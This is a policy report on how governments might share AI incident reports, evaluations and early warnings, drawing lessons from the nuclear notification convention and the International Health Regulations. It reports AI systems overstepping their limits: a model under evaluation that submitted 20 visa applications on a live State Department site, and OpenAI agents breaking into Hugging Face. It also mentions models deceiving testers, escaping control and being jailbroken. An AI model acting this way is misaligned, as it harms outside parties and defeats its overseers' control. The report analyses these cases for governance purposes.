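# Incident Reporting, Shared Model Evaluations and Early Warning in International AI Cooperation

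## Three ways for governments to tell each other about AI risk

Governments can cooperate on the risks of advanced AI without a treaty that limits the technology. In incident reporting, a government tells others that an AI system has caused harm. In an evaluation exchange, governments or their testing institutes compare the methods and results of their tests on AI models, or give each other access to the models. An early warning alerts other governments while there is still time to prevent or contain the harm. Governments have used such arrangements for decades to deal with nuclear accidents, epidemics, air crashes and cyberattacks, but those for AI are recent and limited. In September 2026 the United States was still proposing to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks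 With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job. The strongest current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are examples. As more capable models appear, a model can drop out of this category while people still use it and it can still do damage.

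Much policy work on AI incidents starts from definitions by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to such harm. In one incident in December 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, found that they could upload a photograph of a real person and have the system undress them. Grok produced thousands of such images an hour, some of them of minors, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

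A single episode from 2026 illustrates several of the other terms. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. That was a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. When the practice page failed to load, the model located the genuine form on the State Department's public website and used that instead. It sent in 20 visa applications this way in May and August, all of them unfinished. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. The open path from the test to a live government site was a hazard, and the filings were a near miss: an event that could have caused harm but did not. (Somebody at the State Department presumably lost some time over them, so the line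 is not perfectly clean.)

Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents. If a law obliges companies to report "incidents", the definition determines whether a government hears about a case like the visa applications. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared policy definitions and found that most, like the OECD's, require harm that has actually happened. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

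An AI incident reporting system that covers only incidents that caused harm could miss most of the evidence about how harm comes about. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and less than 1% had done major harm. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI.

An early warning tells other governments about a precursor signal, an observation that tends to come before serious harm. For example, a developer might notice that an intruder has copied the weights of a frontier model (the numbers it learned in training). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's oversight. The developer's government can send an early warning by alerting others that day, but if it waits until someone has used the stolen model in an attack, it can only send an incident report.

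### Timing, direction and purpose

| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | After an event that crosses a reporting threshold | From the party that knows of the event to an authority, and from there to other governments | To establish what happened and prevent a repeat |
| Evaluation exchange | At any time, with or without an event | Both ways | To learn what models can do and make tests comparable |
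| Early warning | As danger appears | From whoever sees it first to everyone it may reach | To give others time to act |

Evaluations, incident reports and warnings cannot replace one another. Evaluations let a developer test under controlled conditions for failures it already has in mind, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that real use produces failures nobody anticipated. Incident reports capture those failures only after they happen. Warnings come early enough to help but rest on the weakest evidence of the three, because the harm may never happen. If a government warns too often, others will stop listening. The three methods also overlap somewhat, as in the visa case, where the evaluation itself produced the near miss.

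### Why the Frontier Model Forum keeps sharing, reporting and response apart

Companies hold most of the relevant information. Their main joint body on frontier safety is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief the Forum published on 12 May 2026, separates three activities. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. It goes in many directions and is usually voluntary. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It goes one way and is usually required by law. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, and is mostly done by the affected company's own staff.

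The Forum argues that people who treat these as one thing build mechanisms that do none of them well. For example, a developer that discovers a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, may want to tell its competitors. If telling them creates a duty to report to a regulator, the developer has a reason to keep quiet, which leaves the competitors' models vulnerable. Extending the reporting duty to every anomaly and false alarm is the opposite mistake, because the authority then receives so many reports that it overlooks the serious ones. If the definition of a reportable incident is also vague, each company reads it differently and nobody can compare the results. The Forum also criticizes governments that pass a reporting mandate and assume it gives them the ability to respond.

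The Forum therefore concludes that near misses and precursor signals mostly belong in voluntary sharing. It has an interest in this conclusion, because its members are the companies that a broad reporting duty would bind. But Wei and Heim's review of reporting systems in nine US industries also supports the point about trust. They found that few systems try both to learn from events and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals call for opposite designs.

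The case for keeping near-miss reporting voluntary looks weaker. Companies hold back mainly because they fear penalties and lawsuits, and a government can require a report while promising not to punish the event it describes. Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary but could be mandatory, and that there is agreement in the literature on keeping them free of punishment. The existing voluntary channel is also closed to governments so far. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for nine safety and security purposes. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member firms but names none of them in its brief, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The Forum says it is exploring exchange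 with governments. Until that happens, a near miss reported through this channel reaches only other AI companies, unless the developer chooses to brief a public authority.

Two days after the brief came out, on 14 May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incident management. According to NIST, the speakers included the director of the Frontier Model Forum and a researcher from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Forum presented the same distinction there and added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. NIST's own staff categorized incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or the poisoning of training data, and another for harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. Under its working definitions, an attack on an AI system counts as soon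 as it "imminently jeopardizes" the system, whereas a malfunction counts only if it "caused harm". Read literally, these definitions cover an attempted theft of a model but not the visa applications.

Between governments, evaluation exchange is plainly a form of information sharing. Incident reporting works the same way as before, except that the government receiving a report has no authority over the one sending it. Early warning fits the scheme badly because, although it starts from a specific trigger as an incident report does, it comes before the harm and, if it works, sets off a response within hours.

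### What one country cannot see

A company may train a model in one country and run it on servers in a second, while a customer in a third uses it to do harm. The authorities in the third country see the damage but may not know its cause. The developer's government may know about a weakness found in testing but never learn that anyone exploited it. Sidhu and colleagues describe how signs of an incident are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build applications on top of a model, so that no single actor sees them all. Automated monitoring doesn't catch every incident either. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

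In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue for acting before anyone has confirmed harm. They propose alerting other countries immediately when three conditions hold: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Qualifying incidents include the theft of model weights, a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model escaping its developer's control. They applied their criteria to ten documented cases, of which five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. One of the alerts concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had done little harm but could have done a great deal.

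Developers sometimes cannot detect an incident at all. Gomez and Machado report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and investigative journalists detected them. A network that links AI companies to regulators would have missed those campaigns.

Just Security presents the Grok images as a prime example of failed coordination. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided the offices of X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor demanded a halt within five days. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal. Just Security concludes that countries lacked the infrastructure to act together, and proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48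 hours. But every government involved knew what was happening within days, because the images were public. They lacked a way to act jointly, and faster notification would not have given them one. The stolen weights are a better argument for a warning system, because other governments would not know about the theft until someone told them.

A government also cannot share information it does not have. The Future Society, a think tank, said in October 2026 that governments need to detect incidents at home and have dedicated channels to share warnings abroad.

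### Five questions for any reporting system

Five questions can be used to compare a nuclear convention with an AI statute: what triggers a report, who must tell whom, how fast, who checks, and what happens next. Wei and Heim use seven more detailed design dimensions, including the anonymity of reporters and the enforcement of the duty to report. Speed and checking should have their own questions here because nobody can demand answers between countries, as a regulator can in the domestic systems Wei and Heim studied.

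How incident reporting works depends largely on its trigger, the threshold at which a report becomes mandatory. Wei and Heim give the example of US state data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The same AI incident can meet the trigger in one jurisdiction but not in another. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A trigger also needs a rule for counting related events together, because a law that assesses each event separately would miss severe harm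 made up of many smaller events. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single Grok image would rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, but that the millions of images together reach four or five.

Information about AI usually has to pass from a company to its government and then to other governments. For the second step, each country needs a contact point, an office that sends and receives notices at any hour. Inside the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center does something similar for spills and rail accidents, taking a single report and passing it to the right agency. How companies should report to their own governments is unsettled. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it had put an official in charge of designing the process. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and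 Presta, 2026), at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

Existing rules differ widely on how quickly incidents must be reported. India applies the six-hour deadline in its cybersecurity rules to attacks that use AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 27 reporting provisions and finds none outside the EU and its member states that ties a defined level of severity to a deadline. The Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports because no one can find a root cause in a day. Wei and Heim describe a rule that would avoid this problem by requiring only a basic notice soon after discovery and letting the company add its findings later.

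Governments have the least to build on when it comes to checking reports of AI incidents. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident, and that the public learned of the recent break-ins from the companies, the victims, researchers and government testers. A government that receives a notice from abroad is in a worse position, because it has to decide whether to believe the sender, possibly without access to the model or the logs.

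What happens next can be anything from a fine or a software fix to nothing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether the government has published, since 2024, any record of receiving or handling a specific AI incident. The Future Society (2026) wrote in its Athens 2025 report on preparedness for serious incidents that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

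## Nuclear accidents: the notification system built after Chernobyl

Governments wrote a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents in 1986 because the Soviet Union had not reported the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl on the night of 25 to 26 April. Sweden noticed on the morning of 28 April, when workers at its Forsmark nuclear power station set off a portal monitor, a gate that measures radioactivity on people walking through. Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* reports that the ground at the station also gave raised readings. The radioactivity seemed to come from the shoes of people arriving for work, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* by SGU, Sweden's geological survey. Managers still suspected a leak at their own station and evacuated workers, about 600 of them according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl A Radioactive Emergency Alarm Has Come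 From Denmark*. Managers at Studsvik, another Swedish nuclear site, thought the radioactivity came from one of their own laboratories, according to a Forsmark radiology supervisor whose account Laka has published.

Word reached the national radiation authority around 10 a.m., and its task force met half an hour later, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Sweden's embassy in Moscow then told Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened in the southwest of their country. They denied it, and a second approach that afternoon also brought no confirmation. Persson, one of the Swedes behind the inquiry, told the Kyiv Post he feared he was wrong and had caused a political crisis. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Poland, a Soviet ally, also had to rely on its own monitoring.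 A station in the town of Mikołajki detected the contamination, and the Polish government heard about it "from a Polish service", one man involved told Polskie Radio.

### What the convention requires

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body for civil nuclear cooperation, called its member states to a special session, where they adopted the treaty on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, according to the IAEA's page for the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The treaty took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. It now has 136 parties, four of them international organisations. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list for the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* includes Russia, the United States and China but not North Korea.

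Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Centre for International Law's text, sets three conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must involve a facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, so an accident that can contaminate only the country where it happens creates no duty. Because a likely release is enough, the convention provides for early warning as well as incident reporting. But it sets no numerical threshold for "significance", so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement about whether it has to notify anyone.

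Article 1 also lists what it covers: any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste facilities, transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste, radioisotopes for medicine, industry, farming and research, and radioactive power sources in space objects. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Under Article 3 states "may notify" others of accidents outside it, so reporting an accident with a warhead is voluntary. (The nuclear powers also have hotlines and risk reduction centres of their own.)

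When the conditions hold, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected, giving the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. It can contact the other states directly or through the IAEA. It must then "promptly" provide fuller data: the facility, the assumed or established cause, the make-up and height of the release, the weather, monitoring results, protective measures outside the site, and a forecast of how the release will develop. The state has to report only what it knows at the time, but must add to it later. Wei and Heim recommend this kind of staged reporting for AI, although neither "forthwith" nor "promptly" sets a deadline in hours.

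Every party and the IAEA must have a contact point available at all times. On 1 January 2024 an earthquake struck Japan's Ishikawa Prefecture, and just over an hour later the IAEA's emergency centre had a message from Japan that it might have affected six nuclear power plants, according to an IAEA text on Energy Jobline. No plant reported anything abnormal, but Japan had warned of the hazard without waiting for a release of radioactive material.

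The convention is weakest on verification. An affected state can ask for more information, and the notifying state has to answer "as far as is reasonably practicable", but nobody has a right to inspect. The convention sets no penalty for a state that stays silent. It provides only a dispute procedure, which starts with negotiation and, after a year, allows either side to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of that last step when it joins. Uzbekistan did so in May 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty record on Overheid.nl, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

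Countries outside the convention have no duty to report accidents. If one of them has a nuclear programme, Article 8 lets a neighbour without nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study how to set up a suitable radiation monitoring system. The drafters evidently did not expect notification alone to be enough everywhere.

### The INES scale and the re-rating of Fukushima

Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how bad an event is, since notices under the convention only tell other governments what has happened. The scale has seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events without safety significance, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) rates Chernobyl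 at Level 7, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States at Level 5, and a single death from radiation at Level 4.

Raters assess harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers and controls inside a facility, and the loss of "defence in depth", meaning the layers of safeguards that should stop an accident. The worst of the three results is the rating. Raters score near misses on defence in depth, considering how bad the outcome would have been if every safeguard had failed and how many safeguards were left. A near miss can never be rated above Level 3, however close it came to an accident. The scale covers only civil uses, and it leaves out security-related events and deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation.

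The country where an event happens rates it through an appointed national officer. The IAEA counts almost 80 member states with such officers. It encourages them to post events at Level 2 or above, and any that attract international interest, within 24 hours if possible. But posting is voluntary, and the manual states that INES is "not a formal reporting system". Even so, countries post quite ordinary events. The IAEA's event list for 2026 includes a theft of medical isotopes in Mexico (Level 1) and an American trainee radiographer who exceeded the annual dose limit (Level 2). The US regulator, the NRC, does not require its licensees to use the scale. According to its *Event scale*, the NRC receives reports under its own rules and sends the IAEA a rating when one is due.

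The Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011 tested how well a country can rate its own disaster while it is still happening. On 18 March, a week after the earthquake, Japan's regulator gave the damaged cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 separate Level 5 ratings. On 12 April it replaced them with one Level 7 rating for all three, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). The change came from new data on how much radiation had escaped, as Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) notes, rather than from a sudden worsening at the plant.

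The basis of the rating had changed too, from damage inside the reactors to material released into the air. INES measures large releases in terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second) and converts other substances into that unit. In the Japanese calculation, a becquerel of caesium-137 counts as about 40 becquerels of iodine-131. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. The regulator estimated a release of 370,000 from an analysis of the reactors, while a separate government commission estimated 630,000 by working backwards from measurements in the environment. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) lists both figures next to 5.2 million for Chernobyl. Chernobyl's release was roughly ten times larger and should rate one level higher, but the scale stops at 7.

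So for 25 days the official rating was two levels too low. This means that an early INES rating is a poor guide to action, and the manual warns against using the scale to decide on emergency measures. The low rating doesn't show bad faith, since the manual tells countries to publish a provisional rating and correct it, and the alternative is to say nothing for a month.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

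Japan reported the Fukushima accident. The notification system faced a harder test in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations in 31 European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission that is normally absent from the air. No state has accepted responsibility. The concentrations were far too low to hurt anyone in Europe. According to France's radiation protection institute, IRSN (2018), the highest readings were around 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre and lasted days, while breathing air at one becquerel per cubic metre for a whole year would give a person half the recommended annual dose limit for the public.

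European institutes worked fast. Austria and Norway reported detections on 3 October, and by 6 October French calculations already pointed towards the southern Urals in Russia, as an update in IRSN's *Detection of ruthenium-106 in the air* (2017) shows. IRSN later refined the method. It laid a grid of 720 possible sources over a map and, for each one, looked for the release that would best explain 368 measurements, given the weather. In mathematical terms it minimised

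$$J(\sigma) = \|\mu - H\sigma\|^2 + \lambda^2\|\sigma\|^2$$

where μ stands for the measurements, σ for the daily amounts released, and H for the weather model's prediction of what each station would record per unit released. The first term is the misfit between prediction and measurement. The second penalises very large releases, and IRSN found that its weight λ hardly affected the results. A grid point is a plausible source if its best-fitting release matches the readings well. For points between the Volga and the Urals, more than 40% of the predictions came within a factor of two of the measurements. The share was around 30% at the Russian-Ukrainian border and below 20% towards western Europe. That is hardly a precise fit, but no other region did as well.

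The best estimate was a release of 100 to 300 terabecquerels, which is only one to four grams of ruthenium-106, lasting no more than a day between 25 and 28 September. (Russian tables also show a small deposit at Kyshtym in the southern Urals on 23 to 24 September, so the dates may be slightly off.)

IRSN then worked out what kind of facility could have released the ruthenium. A reactor accident would also have released iodine and caesium. Medical sources are so weak that the release would have required several thousand of them. A satellite burning up would have left more ruthenium at high altitude than near the ground, and stations found the reverse. That left a plant that processes spent nuclear fuel. The trace of a shorter-lived isotope, ruthenium-103, meant that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier, which is unusually recent. Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the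 southern Urals, had a contract to make a powerful cerium source for a physics experiment and planned to use fuel of about that age.

Later work strengthened this account. Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, compiled 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of deposits on the ground, and also concluded that the source was a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, tested whether the material might be military by measuring the stable ruthenium isotopes in an air filter from Vienna. The proportions of these isotopes depend on the type of reactor and how long the fuel was in use. The proportions in the filter matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed civilian power reactor and did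 not match weapons plutonium production.

Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any incident. Mayak said that it had made no ruthenium-106 sources in 2017 and had not separated the isotope from spent fuel for years, according to NEI Magazine. This did not address the main suspicion, which concerned a cerium source. A Russian official said in December that an inspection had cleared the plant, according to the Associated Press' *Russian nuclear plant says it emits leaked nuclear isotope* (2017). The deputy director of a Russian nuclear safety institute made a better objection, arguing that a release from Mayak would have left enormous concentrations in the soil around it. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports that four sites within 20 kilometres had high readings, but that only one of the eight soil samples a French group tested from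 just outside the restricted zone had significant levels. That sample came from the side where the plume had probably passed.

Some of the strongest evidence came from the Russian state. On 21 November, its weather service drew attention to samples it had taken near Mayak in late September. In one village, ruthenium was at 986 times the previous month's background level. The service said the data had been on its website since 13 October. But in the IAEA's report of 13 October, the Russian reading closest to Mayak was from Yekaterinburg and showed no ruthenium.

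The IAEA had asked countries in the region for data and for reports of any event that might explain the cloud. Thirty-six sent measurements, and none reported an event. *About that radioactive plume of Ru-106* (2017), by the volunteer radiation-monitoring group Safecast, quotes the agency's conclusion that it could not identify the location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release". Safecast called this an "honor system". The Russian safety institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion about the source. European regulators asked about taking measurements on site but got no positive answer, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*.

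It is unclear whether anyone broke the convention. The duty to notify depends on an accident's significance for another state, and every European authority agreed that there was no danger. IRSN thought that a release of this size in France would have required people within a few kilometres to shelter or leave. A government could accept both assessments and still argue that the accident was a domestic matter. A lawyer could reply that nobody at the plant knew on the first day whether the wind would carry the release abroad.

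A similar but smaller incident occurred in June 2020, when stations in Estonia, Finland and Sweden detected traces of several radioactive substances, probably from a reactor. The IAEA heard about it from journalists, who had seen a tweet by the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. According to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020), the agency wrote to 44 states, and the 37 that answered within days all said they had found no event of their own that could explain the traces. The agency again could not name a location.

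In 2017, independent detection therefore established that there had been a release, roughly when it happened and how large it was, which region it came from, and what kind of plant and fuel were involved. It could not identify the exact site or the cause, or produce an admission. The first public reports came about a week after the release, so if the cloud had been dangerous, people near the source would have had no timely warning from abroad.

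### What carries over to AI

The administrative parts of the nuclear system would be easy to copy because they do not depend on anything specific to radiation. They include contact points staffed at all hours, a central body that passes messages on, a short notice followed by fuller data, and ratings that a government can correct later. The requirement to report likely releases as well as actual ones would also be easy to copy, and in AI it would cover the theft of model weights.

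The border condition would exclude fewer incidents in AI. It spares governments from reporting nuclear accidents that matter only at home, but people in many countries use the same frontier model at once, so most serious failures would qualify. Measuring severity is even harder. INES can add caesium to iodine because both do harm through radiation, but there is no equivalent unit for combining a break-in with a batch of photographs altered to undress people. The defence-in-depth method looks more promising, since it needs only a judgement about the worst plausible outcome and a count of the safeguards left. It could be used to rate the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed. But an AI scale would have to include deliberate acts, which INES excludes, or it would leave out stolen weights and most misuse.

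The largest difference between nuclear and AI incidents is in detection. Europe could measure the ruthenium without asking Russia, but no instrument abroad detects a model deceiving its testers inside a company or an intruder copying its weights. Some AI failures are visible outside the company, as the Grok images were, but the victim of a break-in may see only that someone got in, not which model did it or why.

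The nuclear cases give only weak support to the idea that detection matters mainly because it pushes governments to report, a role that some other source of pressure could fill for AI. The Soviet Union stayed silent although its neighbours were bound to notice, and so did whichever state released the ruthenium, despite the many sensitive monitors downwind across the continent. Prompt reports attract less attention, so these cases may make the system look worse than it is. Detection did reliably let other countries judge the danger for themselves when the responsible state told them nothing. An AI agreement modelled on the convention would lack that fallback, so it would depend even more on the honesty of the reporting state.

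A substitute would have to come from people with inside access. In the ruthenium case, Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia* quotes a December 2017 e-mail in which the leaders of the physics experiment told colleagues that "unexpected problems" had occurred while the cerium material was being purified. Mayak never delivered the source, and the experiment was cancelled. The e-mail doesn't prove that those problems caused the release, but air filters could not have detected them. Governments could give AI developers' customers, cloud providers and outside testers a way to report what they see.

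## Disease outbreaks: the International Health Regulations

Governments report disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations. They must also answer questions from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, even if they have reported nothing. The nuclear convention has no such requirement. WHO member states adopt the Regulations at their yearly assembly, and each new version binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline, whereas the nuclear convention binds only states that choose to join. The Regulations had 197 parties in December 2025.

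### From a list of diseases to any dangerous event

International rules on outbreaks go back to the 19th century, as WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) recounts. For most of that time they covered only a fixed list of diseases, so they didn't apply to new ones. By the 1980s the list had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments often hid outbreaks of even these for fear of losing trade and tourism.

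SARS, a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, was such a disease. The first known patient fell ill in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. WHO's Beijing office heard rumours of a deadly outbreak on 10 February 2003, and China reported 305 cases the next day, although provincial officials had known of the disease for weeks. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. China had not broken the Regulations by staying silent, because SARS was not on the list.

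Governments had been discussing new rules since 1995, and the SARS outbreak led them to finish. The Regulations they adopted in 2005 apply to any "event", which includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease" (quoted in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). They therefore cover hazards as well as harm that has already happened, even when nobody knows the cause.

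### The four questions of Annex 2

Officials decide whether to report by working through a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases skip the questions, and a single case is enough: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* sends any other event of potential international concern to the questions, including events of unknown cause. The four questions, which WHO's *Reporting events* lists, amount to these:

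- Does the event do serious harm to people's health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a real danger that it will reach other countries?
- Could it well lead other governments to restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A country must therefore report a serious and unexpected outbreak even if it is unlikely to cross a border. The nuclear convention would not require a country to report a comparable accident.

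The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts when officials finish their assessment. WHO expects them to finish within 48 hours, but Article 6 sets no limit, so a government can delay notification by continuing to assess. The United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia all proposed adding a limit (WHO, 2023), but the version that states adopted in 2024 does not include one.

Each country sends notices through its National IHR Focal Point. These offices cannot always act alone. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the UK focal point first seeks sign-off from the health ministry, even for a confirmed case of a disease that always requires notification. It may informally discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before laboratory confirmation.

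### Annex 2 and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ten days later, a laboratory identified the cause as Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus. The table applies Annex 2 to the facts in an outbreak notice by WHO (2026), as they stood on the day of the alert and when WHO declared an emergency.

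| Question | On 5 May | On 16 May |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes: high mortality, with four health workers dead within four days | Yes: 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: nobody knew the cause | Yes: a rare virus with no approved vaccine or treatment |
| Risk of international spread? | Probably: a busy mining area in a province bordering Uganda and South Sudan | Yes: two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda's capital |
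| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Unclear without a diagnosis | Yes: earlier Ebola outbreaks had led to travel bans |

The event met the threshold on 5 May, before anyone had identified the virus. The regulations allow 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification, so a formal notice was due by 8 May. WHO wrote in its own notice on the outbreak that it was still following up with the Congolese and Ugandan contact points about official notification. The missing notification probably mattered little, since WHO already knew of the illness. But according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), WHO waited for laboratory confirmation before telling the public on 15 May. Meanwhile, an elderly man with the disease came from Congo to a private hospital in Kampala, where he died on 14 May. An earlier public warning might have led the hospital to suspect Ebola sooner.

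Most of the delay came before 5 May. The first suspected patient that WHO knew of, a health worker, had fallen ill on 24 April. WHO calls the time to confirmation a "four-week detection gap", although its own dates are about three weeks apart. The virus had probably been spreading for longer. Think Global Health reports a US estimate that the first case occurred around 1 April, and the Red Cross thought three of its workers had caught the virus in late March. The standard Ebola test at the provincial laboratory does not detect Bundibugyo virus, so the first 20 samples came back negative and others had to be sent to Kinshasa, the capital. Fighting in the province also slowed investigators. Some critics blamed cuts in American health aid, though Think Global Health considers long-standing gaps in disease surveillance a more likely explanation than any single institution's failure.

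Faster notification would have done nothing about those weeks. In August, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said of the outbreak, "It had a big head start," according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

### Unofficial sources and the duty to answer

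Others had noticed unexplained illnesses in the region earlier. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, describe four clusters in March and April that their surveillance programme at Boston University picked up from local media and public authorities. Two were in Congo, one in Burundi and one in South Sudan. Investigators visited each one, but the first tests were negative and nobody published a cause. The Burundi cluster affected 35 people, five of whom died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens were negative.

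The clusters may have been unrelated to the Ebola outbreak, and one was far away in the Kasaï region. Bhadelia and colleagues also note that the area often produces clusters that stay undiagnosed, which makes it hard to know when to raise an alarm. Their programme could issue public requests for information, but nobody had to reply.

WHO has more power. Articles 9 and 10 of the Regulations let it use reports from any source, such as a doctor's e-mail or a newspaper article. It assesses the report, passes it to the government concerned and asks for verification. Within 24 hours, the government must reply and provide whatever public health information it has. WHO then offers help, which can include an on-site investigation. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. The 2005 text said only that it "may" do so.

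Governments also have to report health risks that come from other countries. A state that finds an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. A similar rule for nuclear accidents would have made Sweden's call to Moscow about Chernobyl routine. But WHO has no right to enter a country uninvited, and governments face no penalty for a late or misleading answer.

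WHO generally may not share a government's outbreak report with all other states until it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or one of a few other conditions holds, such as the country lacking the means to contain the disease. This protection makes it safer for governments to report early and uncertain information, but it can also keep neighbouring countries uninformed during the days when a warning would help them most.

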